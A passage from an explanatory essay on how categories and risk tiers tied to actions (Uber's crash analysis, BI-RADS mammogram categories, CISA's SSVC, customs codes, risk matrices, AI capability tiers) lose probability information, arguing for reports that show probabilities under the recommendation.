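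The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly, and failing to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The labels were therefore one of several weaknesses, any of which might have been harmless without the others.

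The Volvo's own emergency braking, one of the missing safeguards, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with this system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber changed the design before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer waits a second before emergency braking, and it brakes hard even when braking can only soften the impact. Volvo's system now stays on as well.

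In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It began to brake more than 4 seconds before that impact and avoided her. Because this version also classified her correctly from the start, the simulation can't show how much difference keeping her earlier positions would have made if the label had kept changing.

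## Categories and risk tiers defined by the action they call for

Some organisations start from the responses available to them and define a category or risk tier for each, so their labels come close to the decision partition. For example, a radiologist who reports a mammogram as "category 4" is recommending a biopsy. Uber's engineers worked in the opposite direction, choosing labels for objects and then attaching a predicted path to each label. With guard models for chatbots, the platform usually decides how to respond to each label.

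A label defined by the action it calls for saves the reader work and makes reports from different places easier to compare. It also depends on someone's judgement about which mistakes are worse, which the reader may not share or even notice.

### BI-RADS: a chance of cancer and a next step

Radiologists report mammograms with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, the American College of Radiology proposed it in 1986, when yearly screening was spreading and radiologists' reports varied enormously. The college's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas* (2013) gives the following categories.

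| Category | Chance of cancer | Recommended next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete | Not given | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1: Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another look in six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4A: Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
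| 4B: Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C: High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5: Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6: Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not given | Surgery when appropriate |

US regulations require an assessment category in every mammogram report but don't link it to an action. The College added that link.

The scheme has more categories than the next decision requires. Patients in categories 1 and 2 all return to routine screening, and the two categories differ only in whether the radiologist chose to describe a harmless finding. Categories 4A, 4B, 4C and 5 all lead to a biopsy.

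The College subdivided category 4 because the category covered chances of cancer from just over 2% to just under 95% and accounted for nearly all biopsy recommendations. The College hoped the narrower ranges would help patients and their doctors make informed decisions. A patient with a 3% chance of cancer and one with a 90% chance may both need a biopsy, but they have reason to prepare for very different results.

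Category 5 affects what doctors do after a biopsy. If a needle biopsy of a category 5 lesion finds no cancer, the College advises doctors to distrust the result and repeat the biopsy, usually by surgery. To see why, suppose a needle biopsy misses one cancer in 20 and never reports a cancer that isn't there. After a negative result, a lesion that started with a 95% chance of cancer still has a 49% chance, while one that started at 5% has a chance of about 0.3%. Both patients needed a biopsy first, but if their reports had listed only "biopsy", their doctors would not know which negative result to distrust.

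The latest edition of BI-RADS keeps the categories and extends the split of category 4 to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) report in *BI-RADS v2025* that MRI studies found cancer in 2.5–14.2% of biopsies recommended for category 4A, 21.4–41.2% for 4B and 77.2–83.3% for 4C. They call these rates consistent with the official ranges, although the highest figure for 4A is above its 10% ceiling. The split is meant to communicate the risk and let clinics check their radiologists' estimates against the results, but it doesn't change what doctors should do next.

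### SSVC: from severity to urgency

Security teams often rank software flaws by severity, using the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). But a severe flaw that nobody is exploiting may be less urgent than a milder one that criminals are using against hospitals. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) therefore sorts flaws by how an organisation should respond. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2022), uses four possible responses in its version.

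| Outcome | Response | When to fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Track | No action now; reassess if new information appears | On the standard update schedule |
| Track* | Watch more closely for changes | On the standard update schedule |
| Attend | Involve supervisors, who may seek help or issue a notice | Sooner than standard |
| Act | Involve supervisors and leaders, and agree on a response | As soon as possible |

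An analyst reaches an outcome by answering four questions:

- Are attackers exploiting the flaw? (no evidence, a public demonstration of how to do it, or active use)
- Can they reliably automate the attack? (no or yes)
- How much control does it give them? (partial or total)
- How much would it harm essential services and public well-being? (low, medium or high)

The answers can combine in 36 ways (3 × 2 × 2 × 3). In CISA's decision tree, 18 of these lead to Track, four to Track*, ten to Attend and four to Act. CISA compares the question about control to the CVSS idea of severity. The table shows the outcomes for flaws that give attackers total control but whose exploitation they can't reliably automate.

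| Exploitation | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public demonstration | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active use | Track | Attend | Act |

Flaws with the same technical impact can lead to any of the four responses, so ranking by severity alone would mix cases that call for different actions. Severity is one of several inputs.

The tree has no "unknown" option. CISA tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that attackers are already using a flaw that falls in the bottom right of the table. "Public demonstration" is the more probable answer, so the outcome is Attend, and someone who sees only that label can't tell how close the case was to Act.

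The right set of outcomes also depends on who is deciding. *Enumerating Action Priority*, part of the SSVC documentation, gives three options to an organisation that coordinates reports of new flaws: decline the report, track it or coordinate a response. The same flaw could therefore be "Coordinate" for one organisation and "Track" for another, even if they agree on the facts.

### Customs codes: when the law requires the leaf

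Customs law bases the duty on a product on its code in the Harmonized System, an international classification of goods. Importers have to declare this code. A classifier with low confidence in a code can't simply return a broader category, because the codes within that category may carry different rates.

*Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (Wang, Tan and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a hybrid car with a 2.5-litre petrol engine and a battery that charges from a wall socket. The correct code is 8703.60. Code 8703.23 covers cars with only a petrol engine, and 8703.40 covers hybrids that can't be plugged in. A program that matches words could easily choose either of these wrong codes because the description mentions a petrol engine and an electric motor.

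Their system turns the regulations into a tree. At each step down the tree, a language model compares the available branches, along with their definitions, exclusions and thresholds. The researchers tested the system on 370 straightforward products and 370 hard ones, which resembled products with other codes. One pair of hard cases was two aluminium strips with different codes, one nearly pure aluminium and the other an alloy.

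| Level of the code | Straightforward products correct | Hard products correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.0% | 84.8% |
| Second | 95.3% | 73.0% |
| Third | 90.4% | 58.3% |

The system did better on the hard products than the best rival method (47.9%) and far better than a language model without the regulations (17.9%), but it still gave more than two in five of them the wrong final code. Errors accumulated with each level. About 80% of the hard products on the right branch at the second level also got the right third-level code.

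These figures don't show how often an importer would pay the wrong duty, since two codes can carry the same rate. But the researchers revised or removed descriptions that lacked a decisive detail, and real paperwork may often lack such details. Their system can flag a case as uncertain, but they left testing that feature to future work.

The probabilities of different codes can show a clerk which fact to look for. For the hybrid car, the clerk could ask whether it plugs into a wall socket. But the importer can't use the probabilities to average the duties. If one code carries a 5% duty and another 15%, and each has a probability of 0.5, paying 10% would not be correct under either code.

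### What coarse tiers lose

Many organisations define their tiers with a risk matrix, a grid with the frequency of a hazard on one side and its severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a word such as "medium", which usually implies a response. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%), and that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

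The second fault appears even in a matrix with four cells. In one such matrix, frequency and severity are on scales from 0 to 1, values below 0.5 are "low" and values above it are "high", and risk is defined as frequency × severity. A hazard that is low on both scales is rated "low", and one that is high on only one of them is rated "medium".

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Actual risk |
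|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 (low) | 0.40 (low) | Low | 0.140 |
| B | 0.05 (low) | 0.70 (high) | Medium | 0.035 |

A is four times as great a risk as B, but the matrix ranks B higher. In both rows, frequency and severity add up to 0.75. Among hazards with that sum, those rated "low" have a risk above 0.125 and those rated "medium" have a risk below it, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two ratings wrong. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Such hazards may be common, because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

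In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) checked whether a risk matrix would put smaller risks in higher tiers than larger ones. They used Canadian data on 12 infections spread by blood transfusion, in which more severe infections tended to be rarer (correlation −0.81). The matrix ranked the real infections correctly, and they found reversals only after adding invented cases that fitted the overall pattern. Two of the invented cases were in the medium tier with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus, a real infection in the low tier, had a risk of 3.

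The real data did confirm another of Cox's criticisms, that one tier can hold very different risks. Calculated risks in the low tier ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations can keep using matrices to inform decisions but shouldn't let a matrix alone determine them. The severity scores in their study were judgements made in steps of ten, so the calculated risks are rough too.

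Numbering the rows and columns of a risk matrix doesn't make it more exact, because the numbers show only the order of the grades, not the distances between them. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, criticises an example in British aviation guidance that multiplies the two numbers. The result implies that a "remote" but "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" but "major" one.

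Rounding a probability loses information even when severity plays no part. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, a general who had worked on the plan regretted for years that he hadn't insisted on figures. He thought that others had misread the word "fair" in the military's assessment of the plan's chances. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the effect of such vagueness on 888,328 forecasts about world politics. Replacing the forecasters' numbers with coarser values that matched common expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

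The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows where the loss comes from. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts r, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The second term is the penalty for rounding. Suppose we divide the scale into seven equal bins and replace each forecast with the midpoint of its bin.

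| True probability | Rounded forecast | Expected score, exact | Expected score, rounded | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.071 | 0.0196 | 0.0222 | 13% |
| 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.2400 | 0.2418 | 0.8% |

In this example, rounding distorts the confident forecast proportionally more. It can also lead to a worse decision if it moves a forecast across the cut-off. With the biopsy losses used earlier, a doctor should take a sample if the chance of cancer is above 0.048. Lesions with chances of 0.02 and 0.12 fall in the same bin, so both are rounded to 0.071. The doctor would then biopsy both, although the first lesion has an expected loss of 0.98 with a biopsy and 0.40 without. Rounding a chance of 0.40 to 0.357 would not change the decision, because both numbers are far above the cut-off.

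Putting a bin edge at the cut-off would prevent this mistake, and BI-RADS uses its 2% line this way. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) takes a similar approach to public warnings about hazards such as storms. Its framework derives each warning level from a probability forecast instead of relying on loosely worded grades, and includes a way to score the warnings afterwards.

### Capability tiers for AI models

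Developers of the most capable AI models also use tiers that call for a response. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical, which it applies to biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches High for biological and chemical threats if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat of either kind.

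OpenAI may release a model at the High level only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development. An earlier version of the framework also had low and medium levels, but OpenAI dropped them because it did not use them in applying the framework. This in effect merged categories that called for the same action.

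Models near the threshold are hard to classify because tests can rarely prove what a novice could achieve with a model's help. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in biology, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

The reasoning is similar to that for the biopsy. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 100 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one, the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. But the label "High" then covers both models that have clearly passed the threshold and models that might have, and someone who sees only the label can't tell which. Calling a lesion with a 10% chance of cancer "malignant" was misleading for the same reason.

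A slight difference in capability can also lead to a large difference in required safeguards. A model just below a tier's threshold needs none of the safeguards that the tier requires, which gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to interpret doubtful evidence as placing its model below the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Publishing the test results along with the tier would let outsiders judge how close the decision was.

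### Putting the probabilities under the recommendation

A report can recommend an action and also show the numbers behind it. For the skin lesion in the running example, it might look like this:

```
RECOMMENDATION     Biopsy

Chance of cancer   0.60  (biopsy recommended above 0.048)
Assumption         A missed cancer is 20 times as bad as
                   a needless biopsy

Malignant          Melanoma 0.25
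                   Basal cell carcinoma 0.20
                   Actinic keratosis or
                   intraepithelial carcinoma 0.15
Benign             Nevus 0.30
                   Other benign lesions 0.10
```

A report that gave only the word "Biopsy" would be the same for a lesion with a 0.06 chance of cancer and one with a 0.95 chance, and a doctor with a new test result would have no probability to update. The lower lines of the report supply this missing information. BI-RADS similarly attaches probability ranges to its categories, and the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Mammogram Report* includes them for patients. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numerical probabilities to verbal descriptions of uncertainty rather than replacing the words. An SSVC report could read "Attend, but Act if attackers are already using the flaw (40% likely)".

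Action labels also depend on someone else's judgment of how bad each kind of error is. The 2% biopsy threshold in BI-RADS makes sense if a six-month delay in finding a cancer is about 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy, because 1/(1 + 49) = 0.02. The American College of Radiology doesn't state any such ratio, and a patient who put it at 20 would want a biopsy only if her risk were above about 4.8%. Category 4A is too coarse for her because it covers risks from 2% to 10%, which fall on both sides of her threshold. An exact probability would let her decide, if radiologists could estimate it that precisely.

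The 2013 atlas already leaves some room for such differences. In its preface, the American College of Radiology describes a finding that is correctly placed in category 3 but goes to biopsy because the patient or doctor insists. Earlier editions tied that category to a follow-up scan. The radiologist can now report category 3 without recommending the scan, and doesn't have to exaggerate the risk to justify the biopsy.

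Letting users set cut-offs based on their own losses isn't always an improvement. A government department that delays fixing a flaw may expose other departments to attack, and a company that releases a dangerous model doesn't bear all the harm. Such cases are a good argument for one cut-off that everyone must follow. The layered report still helps, because it states the assumption behind that cut-off and people can challenge it.

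Labels also become outdated when policy changes. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets new deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, one reason was that AI has increased the number of flaws people find and shortened the time available to fix them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave its suppliers until 7 December to adopt matching rules.

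CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the directive's decision table. The response depends on whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, whether the affected machine is reachable from a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. The 16 combinations lead to five outcomes, which range from fixing the flaw at the next major upgrade to fixing it within three days and searching for signs of intrusion.

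Some flaws that attackers are using give them total control, but can't be exploited automatically and would do little harm to essential services. The 2022 tree puts such a flaw under Track, to be fixed on the standard schedule. If the flaw is on CISA's list, the 2026 table allows 14 days, or three days plus the search if the machine is publicly reachable. The new table no longer includes harm to essential services. An agency that had stored only the word "Track" would have to analyse the flaw again, while one that had stored the answers to the four questions would need to check only the list and the machine's exposure.

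The actions tied to medical categories have also changed. Radiologists originally used category 5 for lesions that surgeons might remove without a prior biopsy, but surgeons now rarely do this. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) also rewrote the advice for category 6 because new treatments may not involve surgery. A report that stores probabilities remains useful after changes like these, but new evidence can make the probabilities out of date. For example, the new edition classes a single widened milk duct as benign in many women without symptoms, whereas the old one classed it as suspicious unless doctors could show a harmless cause. To update an old report of that finding, a clinic would need the radiologist's description or the images.

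Reviewers may still approve whatever the top line recommends. Layering may do little to prevent this, because a busy reviewer can ignore the numbers. In the skin-cancer experiment described earlier, people who saw all seven probabilities and changed their minds nearly always switched to the network's first choice. A designer could ask reviewers for their own decision before revealing the recommendation, or highlight cases close to the cut-off. The decision to biopsy deserves more thought when the chance of cancer is 0.05 than when it is 0.60, although the recommendation is the same.

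Research on weather forecasts provides some evidence for the layered design as a whole. In a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid. Adding a probability to the forecast made people follow the advice more often and improved their decisions. However, following the advice more often doesn't show that they examined it more closely.

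Researchers don't appear to have run a comparable test with an AI classifier that reports at several levels of detail. Such a test would show one group of reviewers only the recommendation, another only the probabilities, and a third both. It would need to include recommendations that conflict with the underlying probabilities, since those are the cases where a reviewer who reads both could catch a mistake.
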